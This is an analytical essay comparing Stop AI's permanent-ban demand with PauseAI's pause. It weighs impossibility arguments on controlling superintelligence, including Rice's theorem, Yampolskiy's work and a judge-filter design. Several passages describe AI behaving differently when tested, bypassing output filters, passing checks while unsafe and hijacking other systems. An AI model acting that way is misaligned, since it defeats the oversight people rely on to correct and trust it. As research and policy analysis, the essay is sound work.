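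A computer with Watson's speed could perform about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If Stop AI had set its cap at that level, it would have permitted AlexNet, U-Net and many other narrow tools, and the cap would still have been more than 8,000 times below GPT-4's training compute. The group says it wants to keep a safe distance from general-purpose AI while leaving room for specialised tools, and this cap would fit that aim much better than the one it chose.

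### Reasons for a ban even if AI were safe

Stop AI wants the ban to be permanent mainly because it believes no experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever. In its July 2025 press release, the group added that the burden of proving "absolute safety" falls on developers because extinction is irreversible. It tells people who hope AGI will cure cancer or fix climate change that building it for these benefits makes no sense without such proof. This reasoning would support letting developers go ahead if someone did produce the proof, so on safety grounds the ban is permanent only because Stop AI thinks the proof is impossible.

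Some of the proposal's reasons for a ban would apply even if AGI were proven safe, including the loss of work. Stop AI says that AGI would take most jobs, as the companies admit. Governments could replace lost income by taxing the companies and paying everyone, but the group is also concerned that people who enjoyed their work would lose their purpose in life, which money would not fix. The case for a permanent ban on these grounds is still weak, because Stop AI has already suggested a milder remedy, which is to let professions vote against AI tools. A profession could then keep its work for as long as its members wanted and change its mind later. The votes might not protect anyone, though, because customers could buy the same service from an AI in another country.

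The group also says that AGI could permanently destroy democracy. Solving the control problem would not settle this worry, because an AI that did exactly what its owners told it to could still let them rule everyone else, depending on who they are. PauseAI shares the concern and makes democratic control a condition for ending the pause. To justify a permanent ban on these grounds, Stop AI would have to show that no institution could ever be trustworthy enough to control an AGI, and it does not try to.

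Stop AI also believes that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence. This is a different kind of reason from the others, because AGI as Stop AI defines it surpasses every individual human, and no safety proof, basic income or international agency could make that compatible with the belief. It is the group's only reason that leads to a permanent ban without further assumptions. It is also the reason the group defends least, since the proposal states it as a belief of its members without arguing for it. A person with an incurable disease might reasonably prefer a world in which something smarter than people was working on a cure, as long as it was safe.

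This belief is also hard to reconcile with the demand that governments listen to the public. If most people came to want a safe AGI, a government could not both respect their wishes and keep the ban.

Stop AI's newer leaders have added a political reason. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of its leadership council, told Morgan that the problem with AI exists because corporations run the world and do not care what happens to people. She wants the public to stand up to billionaires who build harmful technologies "when we are telling them not to." This objection would also apply to a safe AI that companies imposed on people against their will. But the public could later consent, so the objection supports a halt but not a permanent one.

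### China and Russia

The usual objection to a national ban is that another country would build AGI instead. Stop AI replies that the companies leading the race are all in the United States, so activists must stop them there first. It cites a poll in which 67% of Americans favoured restricting how powerful models can become, even if American companies risked falling behind China. After succeeding in the United States, the group would turn to China and Russia. It expects people there to share its goal because they do not want to be killed by AGI, live under an AI dictatorship or feel useless. If their governments would not listen, Stop AI would help the people resist peacefully, and it says its members should be prepared to die doing so. In the proposal, the group says it is seeking contacts in both countries and could use help.

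Starting with the United States is defensible. PauseAI also thinks the United States should go first, and an American halt would stop the companies that are furthest ahead. Chinese developers could no longer learn from new American models, and China's chipmakers are years behind. An American halt might therefore give the rest of the world a good deal more time.

It is much less clear what would happen in that time. The poll measured what Americans would accept, not what China would do. Stop AI's strategy is to get 3.5% of a country's population into active peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on campaigns against governments. In China that would be roughly 50 million people, and a foreign group would have to help organise them in a state that tightly restricts public protest. The Chinese government would probably treat this as interference, which might make it less willing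 to negotiate over AI. Stop AI thought in early 2025 that AGI could arrive within a year or two. If that was right, there would have been little time to build a mass movement in one country, let alone in China and Russia afterwards.

The obvious alternative is a treaty, which Stop AI's proposal does not mention. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is among major governments and would commit China's leaders directly, instead of waiting for Chinese citizens to put pressure on them. Stop AI's demand to track hardware could have helped, since control of advanced chips gives the United States and its allies some influence over what other countries can build, but the group applies the idea only to companies. Its plan for China and Russia depends mostly on what it calls "faith". PauseAI cannot easily force China to join a treaty, but it has at least proposed one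 that China could sign.

### From AGI to superintelligence

In its early statements, Stop AI asked for a ban on AGI. The October 2024 press release that Ellen discusses in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* was about stopping the development of AGI, and in July 2025 the group still demanded that governments "permanently ban AGI". On an undated event page for a protest at OpenAI, Stop AI also asks the American government to shut down OpenAI, close any other company building AGI, and ban AGI permanently.

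Stop AI's arguments had already begun to shift toward superintelligence. On the event page, Stop AI defines AGI as AI that is smarter than all human experts in all technical domains, and in the July press release it argues that nobody can show that a system "smarter than all of humanity" will stay safe. Both descriptions fit superintelligence better than they fit an AI that is only smarter than any one person. That September, when Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* described Stop AI as working to ban "AGI/ASI development" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

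By 5 January 2026 the group had dropped AGI from its short description of itself. In a statement pinned to its Bluesky page, Stop AI (2026) called for "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence." The call for a global ban also shifted the emphasis from its earlier proposal, which had put the United States first.

Two events in the preceding months may explain the new wording. First, Reichstadter and Kirchner both left in the second half of 2025, and the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who told a newspaper that people shut down when they get too scared. Morgan reports that under Hall the group began to talk about more than extinction, and Kaufmyn told her that it now treats scepticism about AI as a broad cause that includes autonomous weapons, surveillance and the resources AI consumes. Second, the Future of Life Institute released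 the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's signatories gave the cause much more publicity than Stop AI had managed. Stop AI now has the same target but wants a permanent ban, whereas the ban in the statement could end.

Stop AI still campaigns against AGI as well as superintelligence. In February 2026, Morgan described the goal as a permanent and binding international ban on both. Later that year, at a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial over a blockade of OpenAI, members called for a full stop to the development of both, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. In August, the Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* described the February 2025 blockade as a protest against the pursuit of superintelligence,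 although Stop AI's written demand at the time was about AGI.

The statement on Bluesky is therefore the best statement of the current demand, although members still speak against AGI as well. That makes sense given their belief that AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, because a ban that took effect only after someone had built AGI would then come too late. It is harder to tell whether Stop AI still wants to destroy models like GPT-4. A ban on superintelligence alone would let OpenAI go on selling ChatGPT, unlike the 2025 proposal.

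## The argument that superintelligence can never be made safe

In October 2024, in the post about the planned sit-in at OpenAI, Remmelt Ellen explained in detail why Stop AI believes nobody can ever show that an AGI will stay safe. The group had said in its press release that AGI had a more than 99% chance of causing human extinction, because nobody can prove by experiment or mathematics that an AGI won't eventually want something that kills everyone. Ellen called this "a reasoning leap" and tried to fill in the missing steps.

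### Ellen's argument

Ellen first points out that people cannot test whether an AGI is safe before they build it. Mathematics does not help either, in Ellen's view, because a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model of the world behind it. An AGI would learn new code from its surroundings, and its actions would change those surroundings and so change what it learned next. Ellen thinks nobody can model that loop accurately over a long time.

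Engineers know that complex systems fail in unexpected ways once they interact with the outside world. An AGI that had taken over everyone's job would manage much of the environment people live in, so its failures could be dangerous. Ellen expects these failures to "build up toward lethality at some unknown rate" and to push the risk of extinction above 99% over a long enough period.

Ellen argues that even a superintelligent machine could not notice and correct all its failures, because control has fundamental limits. To correct a harmful effect, a machine has to detect it, predict where it will lead and compare the outcome with its goals. Ellen says the machine will miss something at each stage, because its hardware is far simpler than the world its effects spread through. As evidence, Ellen cites a list of impossibility results compiled by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the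 University of Louisville.

The last step explains why the uncorrected effects would be deadly. Ellen's mentor, the systems theorist Forrest Landry, developed it, and the two call it substrate-needs convergence. Human bodies depend on constant chemical reactions that work only near room temperature. Computer chips are useful because they barely react, and making them takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals. An AGI that maintained itself would be a changing population of parts. Parts whose side effects happened to help produce more of them would become more common, much as genes do under natural selection, and the planet would drift towards conditions that suit machines and kill people. According to Ellen, Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

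Ellen thinks an AGI would kill everyone even if it had good goals, whereas the paperclip maker in Bostrom's thought experiment is dangerous because it has the wrong goal. A reader of an earlier post by Ellen, *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, remarked on how unusual its argument was. Most people who worry about AI think making it safe is very hard, but the post argues that it is logically impossible.

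### Precaution and the 99% claim

The press release treated two conclusions as one, though they need different evidence. One is the precautionary conclusion that nobody should build AGI, because nobody can show that it is safe and extinction is irreversible. This could be right even if the true risk were small, because it depends on nobody knowing how large the risk is. Ellen says the steps about proof and accumulation are enough to support it.

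The other conclusion is that AGI will almost certainly kill everyone. A lack of proof that the risk is low does not show that it is high, so Ellen also relies on the limits to control and the selection among machine parts. The 99% figure does not come from surveys either. The press release put experts' estimates at 14% to 30%, a range Ellen distrusted and later corrected because it combined the mean from one survey with the median from another.

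Even Ellen's precautionary argument would no longer rule out AGI if researchers produced a sound model that "guarantees that the long-term risk is below some reasonably tiny % threshold". Ellen would accept such a model in place of a proof of perfect safety. To justify a permanent ban on precautionary grounds, Ellen has to show that researchers could never produce one.

### Does the risk accumulate?

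Suppose an AGI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year that people survive. The probability that they survive n years is 0.99^n, which falls to 1% after about 458 years.

If the annual risk starts at 1% but halves every year as control improves, the total risk for all time is only about 2%. The table shows how the total risk changes with the rate of improvement.

| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Total after 10 years | Total after 100 years | Total for all time |
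|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| Falls by 1% of its value each year | 9.2% | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Falls by 10% of its value each year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the risks of extinction in successive years, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)… As long as no single year is certain to be fatal, this product stays above zero if the yearly risks add up to a finite number, and shrinks to zero if they don't. Extinction can therefore be certain eventually even if the risk keeps falling. This would happen if the risk were 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, though the cumulative risk would take about 10^200 years to reach 99%.

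That last case also shows that "eventually" is not very informative. If asteroids and volcanoes posed a constant extinction risk of one in a million a year, the probability of extinction would pass 99% after 4.6 million years, even without AI. The risk matters for a decision about AGI only if it accumulates over a period people care about. To reach 99% within Landry's 500 years, a constant risk would have to be about 0.9% a year, and Ellen offers no measurement to support that rate.

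Ellen's phrase "build up" may refer to accumulating damage, as when a pollutant collects in a lake, rather than to repeated chances of disaster. The same condition applies, because damage grows without limit only if repairs cannot keep up. If failures add one unit of damage a year and repairs remove a tenth of the total each year, the damage levels off at about ten units.

So accumulation alone does not establish Ellen's 99% figure. The argument also depends on the premise that control cannot keep lowering the risk, or cannot lower it fast enough. Ellen asserts this premise, and Yampolskiy's list is supposed to support it.

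### What Rice's theorem rules out

Many of the results on such lists derive from the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended this to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a property of this kind, such as "never harms a human".

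*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program T and any input, one could write a new program that first runs T on that input, in isolation, and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people if and only if T stops, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so no such checker can exist.

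Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input. Containing it perfectly would then mean checking every program it might run. In practice, they write, the best people could do is accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. They point out that billions of programs already run without any proof of safety, and that people use their phones anyway. They say it is not obvious that superintelligence could be safe in this practical sense, and they grant that computability theory cannot settle the question.

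A month later, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the theorem but say that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system meets its specification.

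The deeper disagreement is about whether a superintelligence has to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that a machine restricted in this way could help with epidemics or poverty. CSER replies that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so engineers could design the AI not to run arbitrary code, just as a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program but has reasons for choosing particular ones.

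CSER is right about what the theorem proves. Nobody has shown whether engineers could build a superintelligence within such restrictions, and Rice's theorem does not imply an answer. The theorem also allows for a cautious checker that sometimes answers "I don't know". A regulator could ban every system that the checker failed to approve. It would ban some safe systems but never approve a dangerous one, provided that the checker's definition of danger was right.

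### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, which follows from Rice's theorem. But they argue for building AI from a few components that developers have proved to be aligned, combined only by operations proved to preserve alignment. Developers can build infinitely many systems this way, all provably aligned.

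In one of Melo and colleagues' designs, a separate program called the judge checks each output of the AI. The system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. Every output that leaves the system has then passed the judge, however badly the AI behaves, as long as the AI always finishes its computation. An AI agent that runs in a loop might never finish, so the researchers would add a counter that forces it to stop after a fixed number of steps.

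This is a real proof, but it guarantees only that outputs satisfy the judge. Someone still has to write a judge that recognises harm, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. An instruction to a chemical plant may look harmless and cause a disaster months later. Ellen's remark about mathematics applies here, since the proof covers the program and not the world it acts on. Rice's theorem does not support that point, so showing that the theorem has been misused does not rebut it.

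Developers also cannot solve this problem in practice by testing every input. Melo and colleagues note that a network with a fixed input of L bits has only 2^L possible inputs, so a computer could in principle test them all. But a 100-character message takes about 800 bits, which gives more than 10^240 possible messages.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

A proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next, and Stop AI expects AGI to improve itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that checking one fixed system at one moment is possible in principle, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe through a change.

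Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AGI supervise the first. Any supervisor able to audit an AGI would have to be an AGI itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

The argument depends heavily on what "general" means. Gumbau Mezquita requires an AGI to be capable of open-ended self-modification, while Stop AI's definition is based on performance. A machine could reject every change to itself that it could not prove safe and still outperform every human. The paper treats this sort of restriction as a loss of generality, but the loss would be small if the machine could still cure diseases and run companies.

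The filter designed by Melo and colleagues also suggests that an AI's behaviour can change while a guarantee about it continues to hold. If the filter, the judge and the counter stay fixed, the AI behind them can change in any way and every output will still pass the judge. Preventing the AI from altering the filter, or from acting on the world by a route that bypasses it, is a serious engineering problem, and a clever machine would make it harder. But Gumbau Mezquita does not prove, for any particular machine, that the problem has no solution.

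### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the control problem has no solution at all. The best that people can hope for is safer AI, he writes, and never AI that is 100% safe. He describes four types of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
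- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them.

As the car relies more on its own judgement, the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that no type of control can guarantee that people are both safe and in charge.

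His proof for explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" A machine that obeys this order has disobeyed, and one that disobeys it has failed to follow an order, so no machine can follow every order. This is true, but soldiers cannot follow that order either, and armies can still be commanded. The paradox rules out perfect obedience to every possible order, but it does not show that a machine would do anything dangerous when given a contradictory one.

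Yampolskiy himself co-wrote a cautious assessment of this result. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of theorems and notes how well each has been proved. It credits the uncontrollability of AI to an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, which used the same four types of control. It marks that result as proved, but not rigorously and only "under degenerate conditions", while it marks Rice's theorem as proved without qualification. It concludes overall that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than that control must fail.

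Results from control theory come closer to supporting Ellen's argument. A thermostat reacts only after the temperature has moved away from its target, so it can never hold the temperature perfectly constant. Yampolskiy quotes a general version of this argument, that a regulator which works by correcting errors can never be 100% efficient. But an ordinary thermostat still keeps a room comfortable. Another result, the good regulator theorem, holds that the simplest of the best possible controllers must contain a model of the system it controls. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem is about optimal control, and that a sufficiently good controller need not be optimal. Ellen accepted in an earlier post that the real question is whether people can achieve at least as much control as they need, and none of these theorems contains an estimate of either amount.

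Yampolskiy also compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument behind the comparison from an interview. In this reconstruction, he argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs. He also argues that a program that modifies itself could store parts of its code outside the system, and that extinction allows no second attempt.

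Comparing safe AGI to a perpetual motion machine makes safety sound more hopeless than the argument's premises justify. Perpetual motion contradicts the laws of thermodynamics, but no known law of nature forbids a safe AGI. The argument also assumes that every bug could be fatal. Aircraft can fly with buggy software because engineers design them so that most bugs are harmless, and an AGI would likewise only need to be free of fatal bugs. Still, that is an extremely demanding standard for a system that is more capable than its designers and might find ways around their safeguards.

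The definition of control can make it look easier than it is to prove that superintelligence can't be made safe. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control is unattainable, and defines it as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. Nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do, but they can be sure that it will only make legal moves. People could likewise be safe from a superintelligence they can't predict, so a proof that full predictability is impossible would not show that total adherence to safety requirements is impossible too.

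*AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Scientific American by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt, nevertheless cites Yampolskiy's 2022 paper and declares that "there is no solution" to the control problem. Yampolskiy was less absolute. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that solutions are either "good enough" or not. Hunt recommended a pause to allow a public debate about safety.

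### Ellen's exchange with critics

Ellen's post drew a long argument in the comments. One sympathetic reader wished Stop AI would drop the 99% figure, because even its natural allies in PauseAI would have to distance themselves from it. Another called the core arguments crankery and quoted a similar verdict from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Ellen replied that Christiano had misread a statement of the conclusion and then dismissed the whole project. Ellen also denied ever claiming a mathematical proof. Landry's reasoning uses his own formal notation, and he and Ellen had stopped using the word "proof" because readers took it to mean mathematics.

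The same critic also objected, more usefully, that semiconductor factories are complex and partly automated, yet their failures do not build up until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that factories need human workers, suppliers and customers, so a factory that harmed too many people could not keep running. An AGI that could do every job needed to maintain itself would not depend on people, so only its own control mechanisms would protect people from it.

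This reply gives a good reason why a safe record with today's machines may not carry over to an economy without human workers. But Ellen has shown only that one safeguard would disappear, and still has to show that the remaining one would fail. The critic also cited the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks people could counter selection among AIs by designing their motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation. Selection would benefit people if harmless systems were the ones that spread.

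Another commenter proposed dividing power among several AIs, so that if one went wrong the others could stop it. If five AIs each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and their failures were independent, the chance of three or more failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000. Ellen objected that the failures would not be independent, because one part of the machinery could hijack another. If each failure had a 10% chance of spreading to all the others, the yearly risk of all five failing would be about 0.5%, which is still half the risk from a single AI.

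The same commenter asked Ellen to explain how any one theorem on Yampolskiy's list limits how reliable an AI can make itself, and added that one can reason about something without simulating it. Ellen answered that an AI cannot prevent a failure it cannot simulate, and pointed to a model that Landry was developing. The commenter was right about simulation, since an engineer can show that a bridge will hold any load below ten tonnes without simulating every lorry that might cross it. The two never agreed on what the argument was, and the commenter gave up.

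In an earlier discussion, another reader suggested that an aligned superintelligence would foresee the selection process and prevent it by using error correction to keep its copies intact. Ellen answered that error correction works well on stored bits because each bit has a definite correct value, but that it is harder to say what counts as an error in a program, and harder still in a whole network of machines. This is probably Ellen's best point about control, and it resembles the problem of writing a judge for the filter. It is a reason to expect difficulty, but Ellen does not develop it into a proof.

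### Landry's work with Anders Sandberg

The model Ellen mentioned was meant to supply the mathematics. Ellen's project plan, *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, says that Landry worked it out over five conversations with Anders Sandberg, a researcher long based in Oxford. The name comes from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit makes the output unrecognisable. Sandberg's summary uses simple mathematical functions to represent the AGI and the system that controls it. These functions vary in complexity and in how much they mix information. The aim is to find when a controller can still keep the output within a desired range.

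If an AGI's effects on the world were as scrambled as the output of a hash function, a simpler controller could not tell in advance which actions were dangerous. But engineers choose designs partly because they can predict them, so a theorem about highly scrambled functions would not settle whether an AGI has to be that scrambled. The critic who raised the example of semiconductor factories had read the plan and expected such a theorem, close to Rice's theorem and with premises too strong for us to learn much about real AI from it.

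The plan acknowledged that nobody had yet proved uncontainability from realistic premises as a theorem in mathematical notation. It promised at least one draft paper by the following April, and a later extension from uncontainability to extinction. Landry and Sandberg appear to have published no result from the project by late 2026. The delay is weak evidence against the idea, since mathematics often takes longer than planned. But the claim that AGI must cause extinction still has no published proof that other researchers could check, two years after Stop AI put the probability above 99%.

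### PauseAI leaves the question open

PauseAI does not need to decide whether the control problem can be solved. If Landry and Sandberg proved that it can't, PauseAI could keep the same demand, and its pause would never end. If someone proved that a particular design for superintelligence was safe, Stop AI would lose its main reason for making the ban permanent, but would keep its reasons about work and human thought.

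The impossibility results affect whether PauseAI should ask for proof of safety or for expert consensus before the pause ends. If Gumbau Mezquita is right, proof could be very hard to obtain for an AI that freely rewrites itself. A consensus standard could still be met even if every theorem discussed here is correct, because experts can agree that a risk is tiny without proof that it is zero. PauseAI would then have to say how small a risk is acceptable, as Leike's "good enough" also requires.

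On current evidence, PauseAI's position is easier to defend. Ellen's precautionary argument supports a halt now, which PauseAI also wants. The claim that no future evidence could justify ending the halt depends on the stronger conclusion that superintelligence can never be made safe, which nobody has established. Stop AI nevertheless wants to require anyone serving on its proposed federal agency to believe this conclusion.

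### What experiments on current models can settle

In much of their work, alignment researchers train a model to behave better and test whether it does. Neither Ellen nor Yampolskiy claims that nobody can control any AI, which results of this kind from 2025 and 2026 could refute. Yampolskiy says a program that only plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Ellen's argument is about machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without people, and no laboratory has such a system to test.

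Successful tests also provide only limited evidence against rare disasters. If a model completes a million independent tests without a catastrophic failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million. A rate just under that limit would still produce nearly 3,000 catastrophes in a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing, which may be false if it can tell when someone is testing it. Gumbau Mezquita presents a related theorem about systems that change over time. For any limited scheme of checks that does not arbitrarily reject good evidence, a system could develop in a way that passes every check while remaining unsafe throughout. The theorem does not establish how likely a real system is to develop this way.

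Failed experiments are also poor evidence of impossibility. If a training method does not stop a model from deceiving people, researchers learn only that this method does not work on this model. Yampolskiy quotes Christiano's view that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is unless they lead to a proof that it is impossible. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone might ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

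Experiments are more useful for testing the premise that Ellen's arithmetic depends on. Researchers can measure whether dangerous behaviour becomes rarer from one generation of models to the next, even as the models become more capable. A steady fall would be evidence that control can keep lowering the risk, and a rise would support her argument. Neither result would show what happens in the long run. If the yearly risk of extinction started at 1%, and researchers could somehow measure it, they might find that it halved every year for five years, to about 0.03%. Those measurements couldn't show whether the halving would continue. If it did, the total risk for all time would be about 2%. If the yearly risk instead stayed at 0.03%, the total would pass 99% after roughly 14,700 years.

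## When a pause and a permanent ban differ in effect

If researchers never learn to build superintelligence safely, PauseAI's pause never ends and nobody may train such a system, which is the result Stop AI wants. A permanent ban lasts only until a government repeals it. The United States banned alcohol in its constitution in 1919, with no end date, and repealed the ban in 1933. In Germany, a temporary shutdown of nuclear reactors became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government shut the oldest reactors for three months, but they never restarted, and the country later closed all the others.

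The wording of a halt is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. But a pause and a permanent ban would have different effects, some immediate.

### Existing models and safety research

PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would stay legal, while Stop AI wants governments to destroy every model at or above GPT-4's level. This difference affects what scientists could do during the halt. In *Pause For Thought*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that alignment research goes better when researchers can experiment on advanced models. He describes a "surgical" pause, which would start just before anyone could build dangerous AI so that researchers had the best models to study.

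Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has a similar use in mind. She writes in *Pause World* that because peer review is so slow, academic papers usually deal with models at least a year old, and that almost everyone who understands the newest ones depends on the industry. If companies stopped releasing new models, independent scientists could catch up and form their own consensus, including on whether alignment is possible or AI must stay below some limit forever. For Elmore, a pause is partly a way to find out whether a permanent ban is necessary. Stop AI already believes it is, so it has little reason to keep the models.

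A better reason to delete existing language models is that studying them during a halt could shorten the time the halt provides. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people who study these models might learn to build much more efficient ones long before they understood them well enough to align them.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) formally models what a pause gains from research. During a pause, a lab's existing systems still pose some risk, so each month of delay adds exposure, but safety research lowers the risk from everything the lab builds later. With the paper's benchmark numbers, a month's pause at the start adds 0.00235 to a measure of cumulative risk and removes about 0.119, roughly fifty times as much. If the research achieves nothing, a year's pause adds about 0.028 with no offsetting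 reduction.

That result counts against a temporary pause but not a permanent ban, because the paper assumes that the lab later resumes exactly as it would have continued without the pause. A permanent ban avoids the later risk altogether. Destroying the existing models would also remove the exposure during the halt. PauseAI would expect little benefit from destroying a model like GPT-4, which it does not consider an existential threat, but the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

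### A simple model of the choice

As an illustration, suppose an agency can end the pause. Let s be the chance that it eventually approves a safe superintelligence, and f the chance that it approves an unsafe one. Let B be the benefit of the safe system and L the loss from the unsafe one, both compared with a world that never builds superintelligence. A permanent ban that holds is then worth zero and a pause is worth sB − fL, so the pause is better only if sB exceeds fL.

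With s = 0.5 and f = 0.01, the pause is better than the ban if 0.5B is more than 0.01L, so the loss must be less than 50 times the benefit. If L is 10 times B, the pause is worth 0.5B − 0.1B = 0.4B. If L is 100 times B, the pause is worth 0.5B − B = −0.5B, and the ban is better.

Stop AI believes that s = 0. The pause is then worth −fL, which is negative however large the benefit, unless the agency never makes a mistake. But this conclusion requires near certainty that s = 0. Someone who thinks Stop AI is 90% likely to be right, and would otherwise put s at 0.5, should use s = 0.05. With f still at 0.01, the pause is better if L is less than five times B.

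A person can also prefer the ban without sharing Stop AI's belief. Extinction would end every life and prevent all later generations, so L is enormous, while B is only the difference between a future with safe superintelligence and one without it. Someone who expects people to do nearly as well without superintelligence could put L at thousands of times B. One reason to make B larger is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry, reported in PauseAI's list of objections, that AI could become taboo and that people might then face other existential risks that AI would have helped them avoid. PauseAI's answer is to state in advance when development should resume.

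The two chances are not independent, since a strict standard of approval lowers both. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Situation | s | f | The pause wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency demands something close to proof | 0.1 | 0.0001 | L is less than 1,000 times B |
| The agency accepts expert consensus | 0.5 | 0.01 | L is less than 50 times B |
| The agency accepts consensus under heavy lobbying | 0.6 | 0.1 | L is less than 6 times B |
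| No safe system is possible | 0 | 0.01 | Never |

An agency that turned down most safe systems could still be the better choice if it almost never let a dangerous one through.

The model also assumes that the ban holds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is repealed, and that companies then build superintelligence with no regulatory agency and little safety research to draw on, so the result has a 50% chance of being unsafe. The ban then carries a 10% risk of disaster, ten times the 1% for the pause, and would be the worse choice even if s were zero. A pause can also collapse. The comparison therefore depends on whether governments would keep to a pause or a ban for longer, and there is no good evidence on that.

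### Yudkowsky's shutdown

Yudkowsky asked for a halt as severe as anything in the two groups' proposals, but he did not think safe superintelligence was impossible. In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, he said he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter because the six-month pause it called for was far too short. He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the compute used for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

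In the same article, he wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that it would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights. He thought the work could easily take 30 years or more. By safety he meant "not killing literally everyone", a much lower standard than Stop AI's demand for proof that an AGI will stay safe forever. He thought an unsafe system was by far the most likely result of building superintelligence soon, but in terms of the model, he did not put s at zero for all time.

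Yudkowsky and Soares have since argued against a permanent halt. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, they answer no, because researchers would eventually find cheaper methods or someone would get round the ban. They also think it shouldn't last forever. Holding humanity at its present level would probably require draconian control of what people think and do, and they want later generations to be free to explore the stars and become what they like. They would use the halt to make people smarter through biotechnology, until researchers could get superintelligence right at the first attempt.

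The argument that no ban can be enforced forever raises a difficulty for Stop AI even if safe superintelligence is impossible. If every ban eventually fails, supporters of a permanent ban need a plan for what happens afterward, and Stop AI doesn't have one.

A person can also believe that advanced AI can't be controlled and still not call for a permanent ban. Tamlyn Hunt wrote in Scientific American that the control problem has no solution, but recommended only a pause.

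### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.

The institute's proposal has been called both a ban and a moratorium, so readers can evidently infer little about its duration from the label. Bloomberg called it a ban, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by The Decoder, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. PauseAI's November 2025 newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, told supporters that the institute was calling for a "ban" and that this was closely aligned with PauseAI's own request.

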